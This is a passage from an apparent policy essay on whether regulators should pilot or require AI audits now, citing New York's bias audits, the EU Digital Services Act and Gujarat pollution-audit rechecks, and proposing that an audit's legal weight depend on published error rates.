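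A pilot is a cheap way to learn what a test costs, what access the tester needs and which instructions are unclear. Regulators learn less from it about how companies behave under a legal duty, because volunteers are probably more cooperative than companies that would have to be forced to take part. A pilot that pairs each organisation with one provider also cannot show whether two providers would agree about the same organisation.

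A regulator that ran its own pilot could fix the second problem by having two testers assess the same application independently. It could also ask some of the organisations to plant a few faults. Planting five faults in each of twenty applications would give 100 chances to measure what testers miss, which is more than most AI assurance mechanisms have provided after years of use.

### Wait for better checks, or require them now?

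Supporters of waiting argue that a premature rule locks in a bad method and gives the public false comfort. Their best evidence is New York City's bias audits, which the city required before anyone had settled what a good audit involves. The city's own review then missed most of the potential violations. The EU's experience also shows that regulators may have to postpone a deadline set before the standards are ready, which penalises companies that prepared on time.

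Those who want checks required now reply that companies won't invest in assurance services that nobody has to buy. The UK government says that market incentives for investing in new assurance methods are weak. When the EU's Digital Services Act made audits of large platforms compulsory, large accountancy firms took on most of the work. techUK counters that demand is already growing as investors, insurers and buyers ask for evidence. But techUK represents technology companies, and it concedes that no profession can yet meet this demand credibly.

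Voluntary arrangements are also fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. But it warns that the institute's way of working is under threat, because it relies on companies' goodwill and has no legal power to make them share their models. The expertise it has built over years would be much less useful if the companies stopped cooperating.

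New York barely enforced its law and collected no data that could have improved the audits, so its record is weaker evidence for waiting than it looks. The case for acting early based on the Digital Services Act is also weaker than it looks, because nobody has measured whether the act's audits are accurate, and having more auditors does not necessarily mean having better ones.

The pollution audits in Gujarat are more informative than either. They had been mandatory for more than ten years when researchers began their trial, and the state had plenty of auditors, but time and guaranteed demand had not made the audits reliable. Researchers could test the reforms that did help, including rechecks, only because the audits were already mandatory.

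This favours requiring a mechanism early, provided that the law also funds rechecks and requires the error rates to be published. It also suggests a better use for the readiness condition that the EU considered and dropped. The Commission wanted the duty's start date to depend on readiness. A legislature could instead fix the start date, which gives companies certainty, and make the legal weight of the result depend on readiness. For example, Illinois could keep its 2028 audits but rule that no audit counts in favour of a release until rechecks show that auditors miss fewer than, say, one serious violation in ten. Legislators would still bargain over that number, but they would have to do so in public and before anyone knew which companies would benefit.
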